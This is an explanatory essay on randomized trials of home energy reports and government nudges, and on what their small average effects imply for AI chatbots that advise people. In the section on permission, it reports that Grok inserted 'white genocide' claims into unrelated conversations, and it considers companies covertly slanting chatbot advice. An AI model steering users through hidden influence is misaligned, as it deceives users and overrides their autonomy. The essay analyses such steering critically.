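# What field trials of behavioral feedback imply for AI systems that steer what people do

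## What feedback trials test, and what an AI adviser is

Behavioral feedback is information that an organization gives people about their past behavior, often with a comparison or advice, in order to change that behavior. For decades, utilities, health services and governments have tested such messages in randomized trials, which decide by chance who receives them. The best-known example is the home energy report, a regular letter or email that shows a household its energy use, compares it with that of similar homes nearby, and gives tips for saving energy. AI systems now advise very large numbers of people, and their advice can also change what people do. How far the trial results apply to these systems depends on what the trials measured and how an AI adviser differs from a letter in the mail.

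### The parts of a home energy report

Utilities usually hire an outside company to produce the reports. The largest and oldest is Opower, which Oracle bought in 2016. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) reproduces both sides of a typical Opower report. The front compares the household's recent energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar houses. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2009) studied a 2009 Minnesota version, in which the comparison covered twelve months and had two benchmarks, the average of the 100 homes and the 20th percentile, which only the thriftiest fifth stay below.

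In addition to the Minnesota comparison, households with low consumption got the word "Great" and those with moderate consumption got "Good", along with smiley faces. Psychologists distinguish descriptive comparisons, which show what other people do (such as the neighbors' average use), from approval messages, or injunctive norms, which mark conduct as good or bad.

The back of the report shows the household's own usage history. The format changes from one mailing to the next, so one report might compare this year with earlier years and another might compare the household's trend with its neighbors'. Tips appear below it, some about purchases and others about habits. Opower draws them from a large library and matches them roughly to the home, so a household with heavy summer use is more likely to see advice about buying an efficient air conditioner.

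In Minnesota, a worker read each meter about once a month, the utility passed the reading to Opower, and a contractor printed and mailed the letter, which typically arrived three weeks after the reading. *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (Sussman, Johnson and Bradley-Wright, 2026), a review that Opower and other program vendors helped to fund, describes newer reports, sent as emails and videos, that use smart-meter data and machine learning to estimate when and how a home uses energy. For example, a household with a swimming pool might get a tip about its pool filter.

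Every household that received a report in the Minnesota program received the whole package, including the neighbor comparison and the tips. The trial could therefore measure the effect of the package, but not the separate effects of its parts. Allcott points out that journalists credited the comparison anyway.

### How a trial measures the effect

The Minnesota utility, Connexus Energy, served about 96,000 households, and 78,492 of them had the full year of past bills that the comparison required. A random draw put 39,217 of these in the treatment group, which would receive reports, and the rest in the control group, which would not. A cold winter or a rise in prices would affect both groups alike, and the draw also balances, apart from chance, all other differences between households, including unmeasured ones. If the groups' consumption later differs by more than chance would explain, the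 reports caused the difference.

The outcome comes from the electricity meter, so the result does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. The households know that they get letters, but not that a researcher is comparing them with homes that get none. Economists call this a natural field experiment, meaning a trial in people's ordinary lives whose participants do not know they are in a study. The design matters because people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

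The main result of such a trial is the average treatment effect. Let Yᵢ(1) stand for the daily electricity use of household i if the draw puts it in the program, and Yᵢ(0) for its use if the draw leaves it out. The effect is the average of the difference over all households:

ATE = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Nobody can observe both values for the same household. But the draw makes the control group a fair stand-in for what the treated households would have used without reports, so researchers can estimate the effect by subtraction:

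estimated ATE = mean use in the treatment group − mean use in the control group

Suppose the control homes use an average of 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, which is close to the figure at all three utilities that Allcott and Rogers studied, and the treated homes use 29.4. The average treatment effect is −0.6 kWh a day, or −2%. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott 2011), the journal successor to the Minnesota paper, estimated the same average percentage cut across 600,000 households. Each home saves enough electricity a day to run a typical new refrigerator for about ten hours. Over a year, each home saves 219 kWh, worth $22 to $24 at the 10 to 11 cents per kWh that one of the three utilities charged. Across 39,217 homes, the size of the Minnesota treatment group, the annual saving is about 8.6 million kWh.

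The average does not show which homes saved energy. It is −0.6 kWh whether every home cuts its use by 2% or one home in ten cuts its use by 20% and the rest change nothing.

Detecting effects this small takes very large trials. At the Midwestern utility in Allcott and Rogers's study, household use had a standard deviation of 16.7 kWh a day, because households differ so much in home size and habits. The typical difference between two group averages due to chance alone (the standard error) is that standard deviation multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of homes in the groups. With 100 homes in each group, the standard error is about 2.4 kWh, four times the effect in the example. With the utility's actual 38,630 treated and 33,524 control homes, it is about 0.12 kWh. Researchers reduce it further by adjusting for each home's use before the program began.

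They also need random assignment. For a later group of about 44,000 homes in a suburb served by one of the other utilities, the program assigned households by odd and even house numbers. Before any reports went out, energy use in the two sets of homes already differed by 0.69 kWh a day, more than the effect in the example. Allcott and Rogers moved their analysis of those homes to an appendix.

Reports might also influence the control group if neighbors talk about them. In its first program, Opower therefore randomized 952 clusters of adjacent homes, each with about 88 homes, instead of individual households. There was no sign of such talk, and later programs went back to randomizing individual households.

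The utility enrolls households by default, and at the three utilities about 2% of the treatment group asked for the letters to stop. The researchers kept those households in the treatment group. Dropping them would have removed the people who most disliked the reports, while similar people stayed in the control group, where nobody can identify them because they never had a letter to refuse. The two groups would no longer match. So the trial estimates the effect of assignment to the program, whether or not a household goes on receiving reports, which statisticians call an intent-to-treat estimate. If the households that left did not change their use at all, the effect on those that stayed is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02), so an estimated effect of 2% becomes about 2.04%.

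Far more households drop out because they move house. Over four to five years, 20 to 26% did so, and their readings count until the day they move.

### Where the trials came from

Psychologists began to give households feedback on their electricity use in the 1970s. According to Allcott's summary of reviews dating back to 1980, feedback and related methods such as goal setting cut energy use by 5 to 20%, but many of the studies took place in laboratories or with small or unrepresentative groups, and many of the methods took too much labor for a utility to copy. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, recount how their experiment with 290 households in San Marcos, California, caught the attention of two entrepreneurs. Their company, Opower, began with a California pilot in 2008, though Sussman and colleagues date the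 first use of the reports to 2007. In April 2008 Sacramento's utility started mailing monthly reports to 35,000 randomly chosen customers, with 60,000 more as a control group, according to CBSM's *Using Social Norms to Reduce Household Energy Consumption*. So many trials exist because many states require utilities to save energy each year, and a utility generally has to run a randomized trial to claim savings from this kind of program. J-PAL's *Reducing energy and water use through information and social comparisons* counts more than 115 sites in four countries, at roughly $1 a report. About two thirds of the 53 largest US energy utilities ran such programs between 2021 and 2023.

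### AI advisers

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, whose advice or messages can change what its user does. A chatbot that someone uses to write code might become an adviser when that person asks it whether to see a doctor about a cough.

The user of an AI adviser has usually asked for advice, whereas a home energy report arrives whether or not the household wanted it. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with its chatbot, Anthropic looked for questions of the type "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?". Chatbot users can also object, add facts or ask again, while a household that thinks its neighbors are a poor comparison can only ignore the report. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, and in 15% on average in other domains.

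Advisers also differ in the information they have. A report draws on meter readings and some data about the house and the people in it. A chatbot can draw on whatever its user types, and sometimes on more. In a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot had the participant's demographic details, survey answers and replies to questions about their problem in half of the advice groups. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that among Americans who use chatbots for health, 29% are very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% are somewhat comfortable, and 26% are not. But 18% of all US adults have used chatbots to get health information that they feel uncomfortable talking about.

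An AI adviser is available at any hour and answers within seconds, whereas a home energy report comes once a month or once a quarter. The adviser also covers every domain, while the report covers only energy. Anthropic sorted its guidance conversations into nine domains, including parenting, personal finance, ethics and spirituality. Health and wellness made up 27% of the conversations and careers 26%.

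Advice is different from delegated action, in which an AI system carries out a task for the user. An adviser might suggest turning the heating down at night, and the user then does it or forgets. A system that controls the thermostat turns it down itself, without anyone having to change their habits. (Roughly one in ten US adults have a thermostat with AI features, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*.) Energy researchers make a similar distinction. For example, Sussman and colleagues exclude from their review any technology that removes the need for human action, such as lights with motion sensors.

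OpenAI uses a related distinction to classify ChatGPT messages. Its *Signals individual data* defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting the chatbot to produce an output or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without wanting either. In mid-2025 the split was 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) showed that asking was still the largest category outside work a year later, and that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere. These categories only roughly match advice and delegated action. A request for a draft resignation letter counts as "doing", but the user still has to decide whether to send it.

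Estimates of how many people ask AI for personal advice depend on what surveys count. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that 20% of adults had used chatbots for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information, and 10% for emotional support or advice. When Pew asked in June about eight health purposes, 34% of adults named at least one, and 15% had used a chatbot to help decide whether to go to a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports a similar figure of 32% for the past year. The share of Americans who turn to AI for health information and advice at least monthly rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026, according to KSYL's *Americans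 are increasingly using AI bots*.

Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data which suggest that up to 20% of chatbot users, rather than of all adults, regularly ask for personal advice. Anthropic reports a lower figure, about 6% of conversations. However, it counted one conversation for each of about 639,000 users, who may have asked for guidance on other days, and it excluded requests for plain information. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users, and "practical guidance" is one of its most common uses.

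None of these counts shows what people did next. No meter records whether someone took the job or saw the doctor, and Anthropic says it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Luettgau and colleagues asked their participants two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice. Their trial was randomized, as the energy trials were, but it was not a natural field experiment, because participants had signed up through an online research panel and knew that the advice came from an AI.

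## Four readings of what the trials imply for AI

Home energy reports, which are letters sent to households, cut average electricity use by about 2%, and people who write about AI and behavior would draw very different conclusions from that figure. Some expect the same limits to keep the effects of AI advisers small. Others think the reports had little effect because of the limitations of letters, which AI removes. Some researchers distrust averages because they can hide large gains for some people and large harms to others. Some philosophers and lawyers care more about whether people agreed to be influenced than about how much their behavior changed. Most of these writers were writing about elections, online platforms or public policy, so applying their arguments to feedback trials often requires further inference.

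### Effects will stay small

In *Don't panic yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) make the case for small effects in elections. They argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever the technology, because most messages do little when they go against people's incentives, preferences or values. Campaigns urging people to quit smoking, for example, achieve much less than raising the price of cigarettes. By one estimate they cite, a company that spends 10% more on advertising sells only about 1% more. People also tend to favor their own experience and beliefs over what others tell them, even when they have no reason to.

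AI makes messages cheaper and sometimes better, but a message cannot affect someone who never sees it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult part. Most experiments skip the difficult part by paying people to talk with a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with a 2026 election campaign whose chatbot texts drew replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also treats real-world effects as uncertain, because people may not choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a study.

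A related obstacle is that few users raise any given political topic in everyday chatbot use, and a chatbot that brings one up unprompted risks detection and may lose its users (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of behavior.

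Much of this does not carry over to AI advisers, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor has already raised the topic and is paying attention. But the gap between hearing good advice and acting on it does carry over. A household can read its energy report, agree with it and still forget to turn off the lights. It may also rent a badly insulated flat, where the largest savings depend on the landlord.

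*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) makes a more general argument of this kind about public policy. Chater and Loewenstein are behavioral scientists who long believed that governments could solve many social problems cheaply by changing what individuals do. They call that approach the i-frame, and contrast it with the s-frame, which changes the system of rules, prices and institutions in which individuals act. They now consider the i-frame a mistake. They describe its results as "disappointingly modest", but their main complaint is that it led their colleagues to see policy problems as problems of individual behavior.

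If they are right, an AI energy coach is only an improved version of the letter. It may explain more and nag less, but it does not change the price of electricity or the insulation in the walls. This is an inference from their argument, which is about policies aimed at individuals in general. Part of that argument would not apply to delegated action, because delegated action does not depend on anyone's habits.

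The case for small effects is weaker where people want the change. Simon and Altay's claim is about messages that go against people's incentives, preferences or values, and many people who ask for advice on losing weight already want to lose weight. They also accept that people change their minds readily when they trust a source or meet a strong argument. They think people do not yet trust AI as much as they trust experts, but they expect AI to gain that trust as it becomes more accurate and more widely used. So their reasoning supports a confident prediction of small effects for unwanted political messages, but a much less confident one for advice that people ask for.

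### AI removes what kept effects small

The mailed energy reports came late, gave fairly generic tips, and didn't let recipients reply. If those shortcomings explain the small effects, the reports are a poor guide to the effects of AI advisers, which need not have any of them.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung made this kind of argument in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), before chatbots were common. She starts from the nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers. Yeung calls such nudges static because they are the same for everyone and do not react to what people do.

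Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation function in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps suggests a route to one driver. If the driver ignores it, the software immediately works out a new suggestion from the car's new position and the current traffic.

In regulatory theory, any system for controlling behavior has to gather information, set a standard and change behavior to meet it. Yeung argues that data-driven guidance can do all three continuously, and calls this a hypernudge. The guidance adjusts a person's options as their behavior changes, sends data back to the company for other uses, and is refined using population-wide trends. The argument covers systems that leave the decision to the person, so it applies to advice but not to delegated action.

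Yeung's examples are services such as search engines and navigation. A home energy report also gathers information (from the meter), sets a standard (the neighbors' use) and tries to change behavior (with tips), but each cycle takes weeks or months. If a tenant gets a letter with a tip about replacing the air conditioner, the exchange ends there. A chatbot would let the tenant explain that the landlord owns the air conditioner, and could suggest blinds instead.

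Yeung describes hypernudges as extraordinarily powerful, but infers this from how they work rather than from measured effects. Yeung notes that some critics doubt nudges are effective, but sets this aside to focus on manipulation. The article therefore gives a reason to expect larger effects, but no evidence of them.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) focus on the content of messages. Personalized persuasion means matching a message to the recipient's psychological profile, for instance by stressing excitement to an extravert. Writing a separate version for every type of person used to take a lot of work. They argue that language models remove this obstacle, because a short prompt naming the trait is enough to produce a suitable message.

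Simon and Altay doubt that cheap personalization will achieve much. They cite Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), who found diminishing returns once a campaign tailors its messages to more than a few attributes. Good tailoring also needs detailed, current data, and campaigns' data are often incomplete or out of date. The message still has to reach the person, who may dislike it for being too personal. Campaign staff often leave their tools unused because they lack the skills or trust their instincts more.

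Several of these obstacles are specific to campaigns. A campaign has to buy or guess information that users type into an AI adviser themselves. Simon and Altay reply that data from chatbot conversations would also be incomplete and go out of date, and that outsiders such as political parties would be unlikely to get it. The difficulty of getting the data gives some protection against outsiders, but none against the company that runs the chatbot, which already has it.

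Conversation may also weaken people's resistance. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and are persuaded more as a result. Many think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Velez and colleagues add that a real chatbot is familiar to its users, remembers earlier conversations and can return to a subject over several weeks. An experiment with a single conversation could therefore understate a chatbot's influence, even if paying people to take part overstates it.

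Better timing, tailored content and two-way conversation are separate improvements, and one could work without the others. Simon, for instance, notes that in a large UK study, conversation was more persuasive than one-off messages, while personalization made little difference.

Like Yeung, Sunstein expects personalized guidance to be effective, but he is more hopeful about it. He has in mind tools that serve the user's own goals, while Yeung worries about companies that choose the goal to suit themselves. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argues that many consumers lack information or have biases that lead them to make choices that harm their future selves. Someone who looks only at a refrigerator's price tag, for example, may pay higher electricity bills for years. A choice engine helps people choose among options, and one that uses AI could take account of each person's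 situation and tastes while leaving them free to ignore it. Sunstein also warns that the designers of such tools might exploit people's biases for their own benefit.

### The average is the wrong number

Both predictions so far concern the size of a typical effect. In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (2021), Christopher Bryan, Elizabeth Tipton and David Yeager argue that this is often the wrong thing to look for. Many findings in behavioral science have failed to replicate, and one common explanation is that the original findings were false. Bryan and his colleagues point out that results should also vary from study to study if a program affects different people differently, because the studies involve different people.

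The arithmetic is simple. If a population consists of groups that respond differently, the average treatment effect is the sum of each group's effect τ, weighted by that group's share p of the population:

ATE = p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + …

Suppose an energy report leads homeowners to cut their use by 4% and has no effect on renters. The average cut is 3% in a town where 75% of households own their homes and 1% in a town where 25% do. A researcher who knew only the averages might conclude that the program had become less effective, when it had worked the same way in both towns. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager want researchers to recruit more varied and representative samples, and to study systematically which characteristics of people and places change the effect.

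An average can also hide people who move in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical trial, 50% of the control group see a doctor about a symptom, compared with 52% of those who asked an AI adviser, so the average treatment effect is 2 percentage points. The advice may have sent 2% of people to the doctor and kept nobody away, or it may have sent 50% who would otherwise have stayed at home and kept away 48% who would otherwise have gone. The second case is far-fetched, but the two averages cannot rule it out.

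This problem may be worse for AI advisers than for letters. Every household in the Minnesota program got the same kind of report, whereas a chatbot may tell one user to rest and another to go to hospital. The average effect of using the chatbot then combines different advice as well as different people. Gains and losses are also harder to add together. A utility can reasonably add up kilowatt-hours, since one home's saving makes up for another's extra use, but slightly better sleep for a thousand people does not obviously make up for one person who stops taking a necessary medicine. This moral point goes beyond the main argument of Bryan, Tipton and Yeager, which is about how to produce evidence that scientists and policymakers can rely on.

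Looking for differences between groups can turn up false ones. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference even if none exists (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real differences are also hard to detect. If a trial splits its participants into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants, and the energy trials were already very large.

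### Permission matters more than size

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's ability to make decisions. They see it as a threat to autonomy, meaning people's capacity to act on reasons they recognize as their own. Under this definition, influence can be manipulative even if its effect is small. Similarly, someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if the diary contains nothing interesting.

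Yeung criticizes nudges because people may use them for illegitimate purposes, and because even a nudge with a good purpose can be deceptive if it exploits weaknesses in people's thinking instead of giving them reasons. To illustrate the first concern, Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between people. Critics accused Facebook of failing to tell the people affected. Facebook replied that it was trying to improve its service, but later announced a stricter review process for such experiments. The critics' objection would still have applied even if the experiment had changed nobody's mood.

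AI advisers can raise the same objection. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Claims inserted this clumsily may persuade hardly anyone. But a company could have its chatbot quietly favor certain sources or arguments, which users would be less likely to notice. People who put permission first would say the company wronged those users even if only a few changed their minds. Simon, who expects small effects, also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

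Applied to feedback trials, the argument has to separate whether people asked for a message from whether they can tell how it is meant to influence them, though the two often go together. Households don't ask for home energy reports, but they can see the comparison and guess its purpose. Someone who asks an AI adviser for advice may have no idea that it has been slanted by someone else. The number of people who asked for advice therefore does not show how many agreed to the influence that came with it.

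The view that size never matters is hard to defend, because if every uninvited influence is a serious wrong, so is putting the fruit in front of the cake. Yeung finds a change by Facebook far more troubling than a speed hump because a single change can affect millions of people, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. Yeung also doubts that a notice and a consent box would solve the problem. So people who agree that permission matters can still disagree about what counts as permission.

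### Where the four views part

The four views are partly compatible. Someone could believe that AI advice usually has small effects, that it helps some people and harms others, and that steering people secretly is wrong in any case. The disagreements come down to several narrower questions, of which the first five are factual and the last two moral:

- How much does an AI adviser change what people do in ordinary use, when nobody pays them to take part?
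- Do timing, tailoring and conversation each add to the effect of the same advice?
- Does the change last once the advice stops or the novelty wears off?
- How much do effects differ between people, and can anyone tell in advance who will come to harm?
- Are the people who change better off by their own standards?
- Can small gains for many people justify serious harm to a few?
- Does influence without permission wrong someone who loses nothing by it, and what counts as permission?

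A large, lasting change in a natural field experiment would be the strongest evidence against the view that effects are small. The adviser would have to change measured behavior, such as electricity use or clinic visits, several times as much as letters do, while prices and circumstances stayed the same. Large changes of opinion among paid participants would not be enough, since Simon and Tadepalli already accept that these happen.

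The view that AI removes the old limits would be weakened if a direct comparison showed no difference. One group would get standard written advice, and another would get the same recommendations from an AI adviser that timed its advice, had information about the person's situation and answered questions. If both groups changed equally little, habit and circumstance would explain the letters' weak effects better than their format would. Yeung's version of the view would be weakened most if the adviser did not become more effective as it learned from people's responses.

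Bryan, Tipton and Yeager's argument would be much weaker if large and varied samples showed nearly the same effect everywhere. A trial too small to detect differences in the effect would not count against it. Even if the effect on behavior were uniform, the same change, such as turning down the heating, might be harmless for one person and dangerous for another.

The claim that permission matters more than the size of an effect is a moral one, so measuring the effect could not refute it, but evidence could make it less pressing. If almost everyone who learned exactly how an adviser had steered them said they would have agreed beforehand, steering without permission would seem to wrong few people. Defenders of the claim could answer that approval afterwards is not permission. They would find it harder to answer a case in which a slight, hidden influence was the only way to prevent serious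 harm and nearly everyone, including the person influenced, thought it right to use it.

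## How far feedback moves conduct at scale

In 2011, Allcott estimated that mailed home energy reports cut electricity use by 2.0% on average, and that electricity prices would have to rise 11 to 20% to have the same short-run effect. This comparison makes the reports look a little more effective than they are, because households hardly respond to electricity prices in the short run. Allcott's figures imply that a 1% price rise cuts use by only 0.1 to 0.18%. Still, a utility can mail a report for about a dollar without charging anyone more.

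The 2% estimate came from twelve early Opower programs. Most were in the Midwest or on the West Coast, and all the homes were single-family houses, according to J-PAL's *Opower*. News reports soon treated 2% as the effect the letters would have anywhere, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that programs of this kind could save 16 to 20% of all the energy US homes use. Later trials lowered the 2% estimate.

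### From 2% to about 1%

By February 2013, Opower had started 111 randomized trials, which covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. Because so many trials tested nearly the same letter, Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, could check whether the early results predicted the later ones, and found that the early results were too high. In their first year, the letters cut electricity use by 1.7% at the first ten sites, by 1.31% on average across all 111, and by 1.05% at the 46 sites that started after January 2012. Savings at individual sites ranged from 0.5% to 2.63%, a much wider spread than chance would produce.

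The cause was site selection bias, which arises when the places that try a program first are places where it works unusually well. Allcott found that many utilities began with their heaviest users, who have more to cut, and added other customers later. Wealthier and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program and also responded to it more. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they take less notice of what the company sends them.

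The only deliberate choice was to select heavy users. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, and neither they nor the utilities had much idea where the letters would work best.

Researchers often try to correct for this kind of problem by adjusting for known differences between places. Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites, including income, heating and house size, to predict the average effect at the next 101. One standard method predicted a cut of about 1.9%, but the actual cut was 1.26%. The adjusted prediction was less accurate than the unadjusted average from the early sites. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and the later sites had more such homes, so the adjustment raised the estimate when it should have lowered it. In a nationwide program, an error of that size would overstate the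 first year's savings by about $920 million.

The San Marcos experiment that inspired Opower fits the same pattern. Researchers hand-delivered neighbor comparisons to about 300 homes in a wealthy suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

The average saving in more recent evaluations is near the bottom of Allcott's range. Sussman and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which the consultancy Illume covered 111 evaluations (a different set from Allcott's 111 trials) and found a weighted mean saving of 1.16%. They also gathered 13 evaluations from 2023 and 2024, in which electricity savings ranged from 0.31% to 2.29%. They attribute the lowest savings to programs still in their first year or two, when savings are usually still growing.

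Sussman and colleagues conclude that the reports change behavior at roughly the same rate as when they began, but their own figures fit that conclusion poorly. An earlier review from their organization, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, covered 31 programs up to 2015 and found a median saving of about 1.6%. Their weighted mean is 1.16%. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference looks more like a decline than stability. Vendors including Opower, Franklin Energy and Uplight helped pay for Sussman and colleagues' report, and staff from Oracle and Uplight reviewed it before publication. The savings figures are more trustworthy than the favorable interpretation of them because they come from randomized evaluations by outside firms.

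### Homes that use less to begin with

All these trials took place in the United States, where homes use a lot of electricity. Andor, Gerster and colleagues (2018), in *Social Norms and Energy Conservation Beyond the US*, ran a similar trial with 11,630 households in and around the German city of Kassel. Half got four letters over a year. The letters cut electricity use by about 0.7%, and the results rule out an average cut of more than 1.5%.

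The German letters closely resembled Opower's but added a goal of using 10% less and discounts on efficient appliances, both of which should have helped. But German utilities read meters only once a year, so the first three letters had to repeat the same comparison. The households also had less to cut because they used only about 2,300 kWh a year, compared with about 12,000 in an average US home, where air conditioning alone takes more than 2,000.

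German households used less electricity than US households to begin with, and the letters reduced their use by a smaller percentage. Each saved about 16 kWh a year, compared with 191 kWh for US households that got letters at the same frequency. At $1 a letter, each kilowatt-hour saved cost about 25 cents in Germany and 1 to 5 cents in the US. The German letters cost $505 per ton of carbon emissions avoided, while Andor and colleagues valued avoiding a ton at $38. Costs would have to fall by at least 92% for the German program to break even on that measure.

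An AI system could probably cut the cost of a message by that much, but cheaper delivery may also weaken the message. Andor and colleagues mention a study in which electronic reports produced no significant average savings, and Sussman and colleagues report that paper works better than email.

Results also vary between places when the letters are about water rather than electricity. *Social comparisons, household water use, and participation in utility conservation programs*, a study of three randomized trials, found that comparisons with neighbors cut water use by 5% at two utilities and had no detectable effect at a third.

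### Nudges in journals and in government

Energy reports are one kind of nudge, and governments have tested many others. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials run by two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral science to government services. The units were the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. A typical trial tested a simpler email asking members of the military to rejoin a savings plan, or a postcard asking people to repair their homes.

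The units kept a record of every trial they ran and gave DellaVigna and Linos all the results, most of them unpublished. The comparison covers trials that measured whether people did something, such as getting a vaccine, and excludes nudges that change what happens if people do nothing.

| | Journal trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
| People in the trials | 505,337 | over 23 million |
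| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Control group that did the desired thing | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The average effect in the journals was about six times as large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication, in which researchers write up, and journals accept, mainly the trials that found an effect. They estimate that a trial without a statistically significant result was one-tenth as likely to be published.

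Selective publication distorts the evidence most when trials are small. By convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, and the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error. For a typical journal trial, that smallest effect is 6.3 points, so the standard error is 6.3 / 2.8 = 2.25 points and an estimate must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, as in the nudge units, the trial can reach significance only if chance makes the effect look more than three times as large as it is. A typical nudge-unit trial needs an estimate of just 0.56 points, so its significant results exaggerate the effect much less.

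DellaVigna and Linos estimate that the average effect in the journals would have been 3.9 points, rather than 8.7, without selective publication. By that estimate, selective publication accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the journals and the government trials, which averaged 1.4 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudges used. Academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. Academic involvement in the government trials made no difference to the results.

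Experts who rely on journals may therefore overestimate the effects of nudges. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the average effect in the nudge units, the median academic guessed 4.0 percentage points, nearly three times the actual figure. The median practitioner, who had seen nudges fail in ordinary use, guessed 1.95.

*Scaling Nudges* offers a further explanation, based on 123 randomized trials and two large experiments with messages about COVID-19 vaccination. Effects tend to be smaller among people who were already unlikely to act and when researchers measure the outcome broadly. For example, a pharmacy's reminder may bring in many people who would otherwise have had the same vaccine at their doctor's office, so vaccinations at the pharmacy would rise more than vaccinations overall.

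### The dispute over publication bias

A much larger review, *The effectiveness of nudging* by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), produced a much more optimistic figure. It combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Because the studies measured different things, Mertens and colleagues expressed each effect in standard deviations of the outcome, a measure called Cohen's d. The average was 0.43. If the outcome follows a bell curve, that means the average person who got a nudge did better than about two thirds of those who did not. Mertens and colleagues found publication bias but described it as moderate.

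Six months later, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) published a reply in the same journal, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, which corrected the same data in two ways. One method compares how often results just above and just below the significance threshold appear in print, to estimate how many results are missing. The other checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Averaging many versions of both, with more weight on those that fitted the data better, reduced the estimate from 0.43 to 0.04.

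Their title is stronger than some of their results. For nudges overall, the data favored neither an effect nor its absence. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the data weakly favored an effect. Their case is strongest for nudges that give people information, the category closest to behavioral feedback. The corrected average there was 0.00, and the data were about 34 times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one. Effects still differed from study to study, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero.

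The corrected effect of 0.04 is close to what the large field trials found. If energy reports save 0.6 kWh a day at a utility where household use has a standard deviation of 16.7 kWh, d is 0.6 / 16.7, or 0.036. The same calculation for the nudge units, where 17.3% of the control group acted and the nudge added 1.4 percentage points, gives 0.037. These effects are real, because the trials were very large and left out no unwelcome results. They are about a twelfth of the average that Mertens and colleagues reported.

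So the dispute is partly about what counts as an effect. An effect of 0.04 is hard to distinguish from zero when correcting for missing studies, but a utility can detect it in a trial with 70,000 customers. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) draw a conclusion from the same data that fits both. Tipton and Yeager, who had argued against relying on averages the year before, co-wrote the paper.

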